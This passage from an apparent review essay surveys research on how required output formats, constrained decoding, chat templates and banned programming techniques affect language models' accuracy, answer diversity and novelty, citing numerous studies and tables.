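These gains are small. The last-letter test had 150 questions, so four points is six questions, and Kurt's constraint also allowed only four-letter answers. His employer has a commercial interest in the result, although he published the code. Both last-letter runs asked for JSON and only one blocked tokens, so comparing them shows the effect of blocking tokens but not the effect of asking for JSON. His JSON prompt scored higher than his plain-language prompt, but the two also differed in their instructions and examples.

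*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a blog post by someone outside the dispute, agreed that the original study had major flaws but still argued that required structure can make answers worse. By then the gap between structured and plain-language answers had narrowed. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, it scored 91.7 per cent on arithmetic with a strictly enforced schema and 94.6 in plain language. On last letters, it scored 86.1 with the schema and 83.1 in plain language.

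### Separating the request from the blocking

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how much asking for a format worsens answers separately from how much enforcing it does. They kept the prompt the same and switched constrained decoding, which enforces the format, on or off. They then compared both sets of answers with answers to a prompt that did not mention format. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, using four formats (JSON and the markup languages XML, Markdown and LaTeX). If a reply broke the format, they still searched it for the answer, so breaking the format did not in itself count as an error.

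For the six open models, which anyone can download and run, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues examined 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the request alone produced the effect.

The table shows the average change in percentage points on the three reasoning tasks. It covers several versions of the prompt, so its figures do not exactly match the overall averages.

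| Model | Format request only | Request and blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The last four are closed models, available only through a company's service. The three newer ones did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on the logic puzzles, probably because the template made them work through the clues more reliably.

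Enforcing a format during decoding can also do harm. GPT-5.4 nano's score in mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5 nano handled the same XML prompt well. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training in structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

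Merely requesting a format seems to do harm partly by changing the length of the reply. In 71 per cent of the paired replies, the formatted one was shorter, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. This fits the idea that a format makes models leave out working steps, although a model may also write less on a question because it has already gone wrong.

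Writing quality also fell when five models had to write in LaTeX, with another language model scoring their work 5 to 16 points lower out of 100. The markup itself might have lowered the scores, so Lee and colleagues removed it and had the same model score the prose again, but the scores hardly changed. This is the result closest to creative work, though a language model's scores are a rough measure of writing quality.

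### Valid calendar entries with the wrong duration

An average loss of 1.6 points from blocking can hide much larger losses in individual tests. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a user's own device. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5 per cent of 200 entries right when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 48.0 per cent when the software also enforced a schema. Every entry was valid in both conditions, so a format check would have missed the errors.

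Of the 104 wrong entries under the schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, when the model was asked to schedule a 30-minute meeting, it got the date, time, attendee and topic right but entered 180 minutes, so an agent with access to a calendar would have blocked out three hours.

The schema probably conflicted with the way the model tends to write the duration. A general loss of reasoning seems unlikely, because the model only had to copy the duration from the request. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues does not rule out such a conflict, because a schema may change the order or spacing of the text the model writes before the duration. Ray did not repeat the calendar test with other software for running the model, so a software quirk is also possible.

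Another small model, SmolLM2, did better with a schema. Judging by Ray's averages, its accuracy on a set of simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills rose from about 13 to 18.7 per cent. Enforcing the schema helped because the model had been so poor at producing JSON on request. But its accuracy also changed with the software that ran it.

### Matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues' results were more favourable to blocking. When they held the prompt and the expected format constant, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained output. They used eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, one of which only converted the other models' answers.

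They then separated the gain from enforcing the format from the gain from telling the software something about the answer. On the last-letters task, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6 per cent when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON made no difference, but allowing only four-letter answers raised the score to 71.0. The four-letter limit corrected mistakes the model made when copying a result it had already worked out. Such a limit works only if the builder knows what form a correct answer takes.

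Some of the gain from enforcing the format reflects strict marking rather than better answers. Qwen3.5 9B rose from 23.1 to 86.7 per cent on last letters when software enforced the requirement to reason inside a JSON object. Without enforcement, models often wrapped their JSON in a code fence or put their reasoning outside the object, and Nguyen and colleagues marked such replies wrong even if the answer was right.

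In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's raw scores on eight reasoning tasks rose, fell or stayed level when it had to produce structured output. They then used causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from coincidences, to test whether the format itself or the wording of the instructions was responsible. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and in three of the other five the instructions also played a part.

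That result supports Kurt's complaint about prompts. It does not show that formats are harmless in general, because it concerns only one model, and failing to find an effect does not prove that none exists.

### Where the results really conflict

Lee et al. and Nguyen et al. agree that asking a model to reason in a format usually worsens its answers more than blocking the tokens that would break the format does. They disagree about whether blocking those tokens worsens answers at all once the prompt is fixed.

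Differences in marking explain part of this disagreement. Lee and colleagues recovered answers from badly formatted replies, so a model could not gain marks just by formatting its replies better, as it could under Nguyen and colleagues' rules. Ray marked the same replies to simple problems both ways, which shows how much the choice of marking rules matters.

| Three small models, average (%) | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
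|---|---|---|
| Replies with a valid format | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Right answer that software could use | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Enforcement lowered the score by 8.7 points under one scoring rule and 1 point under the other. Both rules are reasonable, because a person can read a correct answer with a missing bracket but a program that expects JSON cannot. Even where the usable score barely moves, enforcement changes the kind of error. A program can detect a malformed reply and ask again, but it accepts a valid reply with the wrong content.

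Marking can't explain the results for the calendar entries, all of which were valid, or GPT-5.4 nano's collapse in XML. Reddy and colleagues also found that blocking did harm when the schema was already in the prompt. Blocking therefore seems to do little harm on average but fails badly with certain combinations of model, schema and software. A builder can test a particular combination with little effort by running the same tasks with enforcement on and off and checking the content as well as the format.

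### Why size and training matter

Large models usually handle required formats better than small ones, but size is only part of the explanation. On the last-letters task, Nguyen and colleagues compared the same models when they reasoned inside a JSON object and when they reasoned freely before giving the answer in JSON. Both conditions used constrained decoding.

| Correct answers (%) | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
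|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.8 | 65.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.3 | 95.7 |

The largest model lost only 2.4 points when it reasoned inside JSON. But the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did almost as well in either condition, while Llama 3, a 2024 model twice its size, could hardly do the task in JSON. Differences in training must account for much of the gap between these two smaller models.

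*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have also been trained to follow requests. It tests eleven open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions whose answers appear in a given passage, and concludes that constrained decoding often helps base models and often hurts tuned ones. All six tuned models lost accuracy, by between 2.4 and 11.3 points. The evidence that base models benefit is weaker. Two of the five improved, Llama 3 from 42.5 to 59.6 per cent and Mistral from 64.7 to 71.5, but the other three got worse, with OLMo falling from 72.0 to 38.0.

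The scoring probably favoured unconstrained answers too, since it counted a reply as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in it. A long reply is more likely to contain the phrase than a short entry in a JSON field.

Schall and de Melo offer an explanation for the losses in tuned models. On questions that a model answered correctly in free text but wrongly under the constraint, they compared its confidence in the first word of each answer. Confidence was generally lower under the constraint. A model trained on conversation tends to begin with something like "The answer is", and a schema that starts the answer field immediately forces it to choose a less likely opening. Prompts and examples can prepare a model for the constraint. Mistral's base version scored 71.5 per cent with a prompt that described the JSON, but 4.6 per cent when the software enforced JSON after a prompt written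 for plain text.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that the effect of a required format depends on how much capacity a model has left after dealing with the problem. Fan gave four closed models difficult competition mathematics and asked for a long JSON reply with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7 per cent, almost the same as in free text, but GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3 to 34.3 per cent. Asking for the same detail in ordinary prose lowered GPT-4o mini's score only to 53.7 per cent, so most of the loss came from the format rather than the longer instructions.

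Claude Haiku 4.5 fell even further, from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent, although Lee and colleagues had found no such drop. Much of the drop came from a length limit. Fan at first allowed 2,048 tokens per reply, and about half of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the score rose to 84.0. The number of fields also mattered. With a light schema that had a single field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent, slightly better than in free text. Raising the limit did not help GPT-4o mini, so running out of space cannot explain its loss.

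Fan's idea of spare capacity fits these results, but spare capacity is hard to measure independently. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate in free text, yet only Haiku did worse with the required format. Fan argues that Sonnet had more room for the extra fields because it solved the problems both models got right with a median of 94 tokens, against Haiku's 665. In a later repeat of the test, however, Sonnet scored only 60 and 63 per cent with the long schema, which complicates this account. Fan attributes the fall to a change in the company's service, since Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. That may be right, but the best evidence that a strong model is unaffected by the format still failed to replicate.

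The strongest model Fan tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 96.2 per cent in free text and 91.0 per cent in JSON on problems from a leading American mathematics competition. The difference is seven problems out of 133, which could be due to chance. If it is real, strong models avoid the harm from a required format only on problems they can solve comfortably, and a search for new solutions will often involve harder ones.

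### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Researchers disagree about the cause of the losses, but most recommend letting the model solve the problem in free-form text and imposing the format afterwards. The free drafts that Reddy and colleagues tested follow this principle.

One remedy is to call the model twice, first for the answer and then for the format. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. It also recovered part or most of the lost writing quality. However, it takes longer and uses about twice as many tokens.

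Another is to use a model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it replies. Lee and colleagues found that this improved 43 of the 72 comparisons, and by more on average, but worsened 11. It did not fix the writing. The scratchpads were about as long whether or not the prompt asked for a format, and models rarely mentioned the format in them, so the format apparently didn't disturb the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

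A single call can also be enough. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by Nguyen's team, describes a method in which the model writes freely until it produces a particular token, which triggers constrained decoding for the rest of the reply. In the team's later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens. In *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2026) give the model only the task and leave the format to a separate module, which adjusts the token probabilities much like the predictor of Özgü and colleagues. They report consistent gains over format requests and ordinary structured output.

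Adding a reasoning field to the schema is less reliable. It helped in Ray's tests of small models, where accuracy was 26.8 per cent with only an answer field, 36.5 per cent with a reasoning field added, and 40.7 per cent when the model reasoned freely and formatted the answer later. But all eleven models that Schall and de Melo tested did worse with a reasoning field before the answer. Their task was to find a phrase in a passage, which takes little reasoning, and the models may have struggled to explain themselves and keep to the format at the same time.

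Tool calls are the most important case for agents, because agents act through structured requests. Fan had GPT-4o mini submit its mathematics answers through a tool, with a setting that forced it to call the tool in its reply. In practice the model wrote only the tool call, and its accuracy fell from 60 to 10 per cent. When it could reason in one turn and call the tool in the next, it scored 59 per cent. The builder can therefore keep the same schema and only has to let the model reason before it calls the tool.

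### Known answers and new ones

None of these studies measures whether a required format makes a model more or less likely to find a solution that is both new and useful. They score models on problems with known answers or on writing quality, so they don't show whether formats that cut reasoning short harm new solutions more than familiar ones.

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing unusual answers in a small experiment on film reviews. Four models had to label each review "Positive" or "Negative". Blocking all words except those two barely changed accuracy. The researchers then allowed only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", although the prompt still asked for the original labels, and accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The models could usually express the right judgement in words they would not normally have used, but using a synonym is very different from producing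 a new idea.

Lee and colleagues' results also hint that a required format changes which problems a model solves more than how many. When the prompt asked for a format, the open models got wrong about 24 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. Their overall accuracy fell by only about four points, so they must also have solved many questions they had previously got wrong. Some of these changes would probably happen between any two runs. But if the format causes some of them, a builder with a good evaluator could run an agent with and without the format and keep whichever solutions work.

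## Whether a required output format makes answers more alike

A required format can narrow the range of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. If someone asks for the name of a tree, "oak" and "hornbeam" are both correct, so a model that always answers "oak" scores as well as one that names a different tree each time. Likewise, an agent could propose the same working repair to a login page in every run, and the tests would not show that it had stopped proposing others. The range of answers bears more directly on novelty than accuracy does, because unusual answers tend to be the ones lost when the range narrows.

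### Naming a tree in JSON

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 prompts. Thirty asked for an example of an everyday category, such as a tree, a cheese or a dance, and the last was simply "Pick a word." Each model answered every prompt four times. Parikh then repeated the test, asking for the word inside a JSON object with a single field. The format was only requested in the prompt, and no software blocked any tokens to enforce it.

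The study scores answers by their surprisal, which measures in bits how unlikely an answer is, given what the other models answered:

surprisal = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 to n keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. If the other 43 models answer "oak" 160 times, "maple" 8 times and "willow" 4 times, "oak" scores 0.12 bits, "willow" 5.1 and "hornbeam" about 7.5. An answer that scores one bit higher than another is half as likely. A model's score is the average over all its answers. Parikh compared JSON answers only with other JSON answers.

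Asking for JSON lowered the mean score from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. For "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41 to 64 per cent of answers, and the number of distinct words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly strengthened existing favourites. The three categories that changed had weak favourites to begin with. Among insects, for example, "butterfly" replaced "ant".

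Only six models' distinctiveness scores changed significantly, and all six fell. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the most distinctive models, lost 1.31 bits, or half its score. The others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most conventional models barely changed, since they had little distinctiveness to lose. Thirteen models' scores rose, though none significantly. Llama 4 Maverick's rose largely because it kept most of its own answers while the other models converged.

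Requiring JSON also changed some models' usual answers. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 named "cerulean" in none of 20 plain replies but in all 20 JSON replies. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra named "mango" in every plain reply and "apple" in every JSON reply. Pooling replies with and without the format might therefore give a wider range of answers than using either alone.

### Why JSON and XML, but not square brackets

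Parikh also tested XML, YAML and CSV, which are plain-text data formats, and a word in square brackets. The changes in the table exclude models that often failed to produce the required format, because malformed replies could look original.

| Requested form | Change in mean surprisal (bits) | Share of "serendipity" on "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
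| YAML | −0.09 (may be chance) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 (may be chance) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

Models learn to call tools in formats such as JSON and XML, whereas they mostly just read YAML and CSV. Parikh therefore suspects that training for tool use is the main cause. A model that has practised filling in fields for software may have learned to supply the value the software expects. But all four formats made "serendipity" more common, YAML most of all. Models may therefore have learned part of the habit from ordinary data files in their training text, where fields usually hold standard values. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to test the same model before and after its training in tool use.

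It is not clear why brackets make answers more varied. One guess is that they resemble a fill-in-the-blank puzzle, which leads to more playful answers. The instructions for each format also had only one wording, so some of the differences between formats could come from the wording.

Requesting JSON in the prompt reduced variety, and enforcing the schema barely reduced it further. On the 36 models whose providers supported enforcement, mean surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 with the JSON request, and 1.53 when the schema was also enforced. Turning off constrained decoding but keeping the request in the prompt would therefore restore very little variety.

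It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. They act through structured requests, but Parikh did not test tool calls, and choosing a tree is much simpler than choosing a repair. The prompts also had no bad answers, so the study can't show whether JSON removed anything useful.

### How alike the answers already are

Models give similar answers even without a required format. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that different models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another far more than people's did. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that variety had declined over three years of model releases.

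The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. Of the answers from 43 models that the original team shared with them, 90 per cent compared time to a river and only 3 per cent compared it to weaving. The rest used many different metaphors, each of them rare.

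Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to unrelated prompts are bound to differ more. They instead took pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs still passed the original study's threshold for high similarity, compared with about 61 per cent of all same-prompt pairs in the original study under one sampling method. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. The original study also collected no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

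One-word answers avoid the problem with the threshold because they either match or they don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) extended the plain-text test to 105 models and 96 prompts, and compared 20 of the categories with lists American students made around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of those 20 categories. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the models' trees but only 31 per cent of the students' first answers. On average, the top answer made up 69 per cent of the models' replies and 36 per cent of the students'. The methods differed, since the students listed many examples, but the gap is large.

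Letting a model reason before it answers may protect accuracy under a required format but also make its answers more alike. Of 25 models in the census that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, and mean surprisal fell from 2.10 bits to 1.54.

Training seems to strengthen preferences that models already have. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) studied base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt opened with the assistant-like phrase "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 per cent of the model's metaphors used its favourite comparison, a river.

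In another experiment, researchers trained the same base model on about 1,000 examples of instructions and answers. Thirty of these taught the model the form of a metaphor without mentioning the test topics, yet it developed a favourite comparison for four of the five topics. Adding one example that called time a sandwich did not make the model use sandwiches, though five to seven copies of an equally odd example could make it adopt that example's comparison. This fits the finding that JSON usually strengthens an existing favourite. But the trained versions sometimes had a different favourite from the base model, so training can also affect which comparison becomes the favourite.

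### Chat templates

Most chat models also work inside a chat template, a set of markers, hidden from users, that software puts around each message to identify the speaker. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction on five small open models and nine tasks, from completing stories to recommending books. The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons.

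In one test, a model was asked 1,024 times for a random news item. With the chat template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science. Without it, they also covered subjects such as sport, health and politics. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even plain labels for the user and the assistant reduced it. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it, and asking the model to be creative usually failed to close the gap.

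Some of the extra variety may come from models following instructions less well when their usual markers are missing. Yun and colleagues trained a small model with the template and found that it solved 39 per cent of school arithmetic problems with the markers and 24 per cent without them. They also had it write up to 32 responses to each of 805 questions and used another model to pick the best. Using the template gave better results however many responses there were to choose from, so the extra variety did not help in this test, even with an evaluator. The evaluator may have favoured familiar answers, a bias that *Artificial Hivemind* reports in such models.

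A version trained on bare instructions from the start gave more varied responses than the templated version on eight of the nine tasks, and its best responses won more often. Dropping a format that a model has learned to rely on may therefore lower quality, but training the model without that format doesn't have to.

### Whether less variety means fewer good solutions

A model can become less varied overall and still produce more distinct solutions that work. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that described the input but not what to do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different only if their outputs differed.

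Models trained on people's preferences wrote code that looked more alike than base models' code, but produced more distinct valid programs. Among the valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than models trained only on example answers. They still produced more distinct valid programs because so many more of their programs ran. Suppose one model writes 10 valid programs, all different, and another writes 28, of which 15 are different. The second model repeats itself far more but still produces five more distinct programs.

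The comparison concerns training, not output formats, and a program that runs may still be useless. But the same reasoning applies to a required format such as JSON. For an agent that can test 20 repairs, as in the earlier login example, a format that narrows the range of answers does little harm if it mostly removes useless ones.

### Restoring variety within a grammar

Some researchers have tried to make outputs more varied without dropping the constraint. Software that enforces a grammar can represent it as a map, with a point for each stage of a valid output and a route for each permitted next character. Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, had a small model write 1,000 email addresses under ordinary constrained decoding. Together, the addresses reached only 19 per cent of the points on the map. Raising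 the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased this to 23 per cent.

Their method counts how often earlier outputs took each route, then raises the scores of tokens that lead along less-used ones. A penalty keeps the model from looping. The addresses produced this way reached 95 per cent of the points. They also tested an email-address checker more thoroughly, raising the share of the program's branches that ran from 46 to 59 per cent. The method was about 11 per cent slower on average, and it made free text noticeably less natural.

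*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* describes a different method, meant to recover the model's own odds among valid outputs. The software cuts a valid output short, writes a new ending under the grammar, and keeps or rejects the result based on the probability the model assigns it. After ten rounds, the outputs served as starting points for an automatic search for bugs in SQLite, a database program. The search ran 33.7 per cent of the program's branches, compared with 28.3 per cent when the starting points came from ordinary constrained decoding. The version of the method that reached the most branches was not the one closest to the model's own odds, though the differences were small.

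Variety is useful in itself when the aim is to test every part of a program, but an agent's task is usually different. An unusual email address is not a new idea, and a schema with a single text field has almost no structure to vary. Recovering the model's own probabilities would not undo the effect of a JSON request either, because those probabilities already reflect the request. A builder could instead ask for the answer in plain text and convert it to JSON in a second call, which often improved accuracy in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. This should also preserve the range of answers the model gives in plain text, because the first call would not mention JSON, but neither they nor Parikh tested this.

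## Whether taking away the usual method produces new ones

Asking for a particular format tends to make a model's usual answer more common, whereas banning its usual method is meant to rule that answer out. On the channelling view, an agent barred from its usual method should look for another that works. In the invented login example, such a ban made a new and useful repair more likely, but most answers were useless. Researchers have run versions of this experiment with real models.

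### Denial prompting

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, introduced a procedure called denial prompting, which works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a program that solves a problem.
2. In a separate query, GPT-4 picks out the techniques in that program from a list of 34, such as loops, recursion and sorting.
3. The software chooses one of these techniques at random and adds a line to the problem forbidding it.
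4. GPT-4 solves the problem again under the ban, and the cycle repeats up to five times, with each new ban added to the earlier ones.

They applied this to 199 problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. In one problem, the programmer must pair up an even number of integers as the coordinates of points, so that the shortest path through all the points is as short as possible. Distance is horizontal plus vertical movement. The standard solution sorts the numbers, then uses the smaller half as x-coordinates and the larger half as y-coordinates. For 1, 5, 10 and 15, the points are (1, 10) and (5, 15), and the path has length 4 + 5 = 9.

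The procedure banned `for` loops, `if` statements, `while` loops, sorting and tuples, in that order. The first three bans barely affect the idea behind the solution, because a program can repeat its steps by recursion and still sort the numbers. The fourth removes the central step, but a good solution remains possible because the path length depends only on the smallest number, the largest and the two in the middle. A program can find those with a heap, a structure that returns the smallest items one at a time. The ban on tuples, which group values, is almost irrelevant. Under all five bans, two small models failed to write a readable program, and Llama 2 produced a request for more hints.

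Lu and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and other models on every problem at each stage. They measured a program's novelty as the share of its techniques that appeared in none of 30 correct human solutions to the same problem. The combined score counts that share only if the program passed the tests and obeyed the bans. These are GPT-4's results, in per cent.

| Bans | Problems | Kept the bans | Kept the bans and passed | New techniques, all programs | Combined score |
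|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 100.0 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 199 | 75.4 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 198 | 46.0 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 194 | 33.0 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 176 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 97 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |

The first ban more than doubled novelty and halved the number of acceptable programs. Later bans added little novelty and eventually left no acceptable programs. The combined score peaked at one ban, as the inverted U would predict, but the rise from 1.0 to 1.4 could easily be chance. Over 199 problems, it amounts to two or three extra programs in which a third of the techniques were new.

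Dividing the combined score by the share of acceptable programs gives the average novelty of the programs that worked. It rises from about 6 per cent with no bans to 17 with one, 25 with two and 31 with three. The working programs became more unusual as their number fell from about 32 to 16, 7 and 3, a pattern in which failures alone can produce a curve.

This version of GPT-4, from November 2023, is now outdated, and it solved only a sixth of these easy problems even without bans. Some of its decline also came from the study's design. Nobody checked that a problem still had a reasonable solution after each ban, and the bans targeted techniques GPT-4 tended to use. Lu and colleagues compared it with human programmers who never saw the bans, by counting how many of their existing solutions happened to avoid the banned techniques. The humans seemed to do better under the first few bans, and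 their solutions at least show that there were often alternatives GPT-4 didn't find.

More elaborate search did not solve the problem. A small model called CodeGemma used far more new techniques at every stage when it used a method that explores many partial programs. But its combined score, which rose from 0 to 0.82 without bans, rose only to 0.08 with one ban and 0.10 with two.

### Bans that leave a known way out

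Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, tried to make sure that every ban left the problem solvable. GPT-4.1 examined the latest solution, added a ban aimed at specific choices in it, and then made a few attempts to solve the problem under all the bans so far. The researchers kept a ban only if at least one attempt passed the tests and a language model judged that the attempt followed the rules. The process stopped when every attempt failed. This method produced 551 problems. A second set of 1,308 problems requires models to combine ideas from different areas of programming.

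A program's score is its quality multiplied by its novelty. Quality is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. For the problems with bans, novelty is the program's distance from a solution written without the bans. That distance is the sum of two measures, one of how much the two programs differ in meaning and structure, and one of how few four-character sequences they share.

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, solved fewer than 60 per cent of either set. Larger models improved much more at combining ideas than at working under bans. Within the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size while novelty fell or levelled off. Wang and colleagues call this "convergence-by-scaling" and suggest that larger models follow the common patterns in their training data more closely.

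Small models may also look novel because so many of their programs are broken. Dividing the published average creativity score by the average pass rate roughly estimates the novelty of the working programs alone, which gives a way to check this.

| Problems with bans | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked | 4.1% | 23.5% |
| Average novelty, all programs | 0.47 | 0.63 |
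| Creativity score | 0.015 | 0.168 |
| Average novelty, working programs only | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Qwen's working programs were closer to the usual solution than its programs as a whole, so its failures made it look more inventive. The reverse was true of Gemini, whose failures made it look less inventive. Comparing two models from different companies can't establish the effect of model size, but it does show that average novelty is a poor measure of inventiveness when most programs fail.

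Letting a model reason before answering helped considerably on the problems with banned methods and hardly at all on the combinations. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, reasoning made models more conventional. These results are compatible because a model asked to name a tree can use its reasoning to settle on the safest choice, while a model forbidden to use binary search has to find another way to solve the problem.

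### What a novelty score can show

The channelling view is hard to test when novelty is measured as distance from the unconstrained answer, because banning a method increases that distance almost by definition. If the unconstrained program uses binary search and the rules then forbid it, every program that follows the rules will differ from the original. The share of programs that still work is more informative, but even that doesn't show whether the new method is any good.

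An example that Wang and colleagues showcase illustrates the difficulty. The task is to find how many hamburgers someone can make with the ingredients they have and those they can afford to buy. The usual program finds the largest affordable number by binary search, which halves the range of possible answers at each step. When binary search was banned, a model wrote a program that starts from an upper limit and is meant to step down, first by huge amounts and then by smaller ones, until the cost fits the budget. Wang and colleagues present this as a real change of algorithm.

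The printed program is wrong because it calculates its upper limit as if each extra hamburger required buying every ingredient, which ignores leftovers. Suppose a hamburger takes one piece of bread and one sausage, each costing a dollar, and the cook has ten pieces of bread, no sausages and ten dollars. The cook can buy ten sausages and make ten hamburgers. The program budgets two dollars for each hamburger, gets a limit of five, finds that five are affordable and returns five. Because its upper limit is always affordable, the inventive step-down search never runs.

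In a second showcase, the model had to write a program that produces a Fahrenheit-to-Celsius table without using loops, formatted printing, or the standard formula "or any direct equivalent". It used recursion instead of a loop and replaced the fraction 5/9 in the formula with 1/3 + 2/9. Wang and colleagues credit the model with deep understanding of the mathematics. But 1/3 + 2/9 equals 5/9, so the program arguably breaks the ban on equivalent formulas, and someone who wanted a temperature table would have no reason to prefer this program.

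A fairer test would give a model the same number of attempts with and without a ban, then count the different solutions that work and are better in a way that matters to the user, such as speed. Neither study did this, so neither rules out that a model would have found the same alternatives without a ban if it had made more attempts or been asked for something different.

### Bans that models break

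A ban can redirect a model only if the model follows it, and the bans most likely to produce something new go against a strong habit. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) tested whether models follow such constraints. Each of twelve programming tasks came with six constraints, two of which Tang had marked in advance as contrary to what a model would normally do. Across 247 runs, models followed 99.8 per cent of the ordinary constraints and 90.5 per cent of the contrary ones.

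That gap is real but smaller than the claim that models often ignore unwelcome rules implies. Two rules about styling web pages account for 36 of the 47 violations. In 17 of 21 runs, models broke a requirement to keep styles in a particular kind of separate file, and in 19 of 21 they broke a ban on writing styles directly into the page's elements. The first rule was partly unfair, because the same task required all the code to be in a single file.

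In a follow-up with Claude Opus, Tang tested eight bans unrelated to styling. The model kept seven of them in all 63 checks but broke the eighth, a ban on urllib, in all nine. Urllib is a standard Python library for working with web addresses. The model wrote its own low-level code to connect to a website, then used part of urllib to split the address into pieces. It had apparently applied the ban only to the main job. Whether a model will break a ban therefore seems to depend on the particular habit it targets, and a builder can't easily guess which habits will cause trouble.

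Rewording the rules made no detectable difference. Models followed about 97 per cent of constraints overall, whether Tang wrote them as terse tags or as full sentences. The rule about separate style files told models what to use as well as what to avoid, much like Stokes's paired constraints, but they still broke it four times in five.

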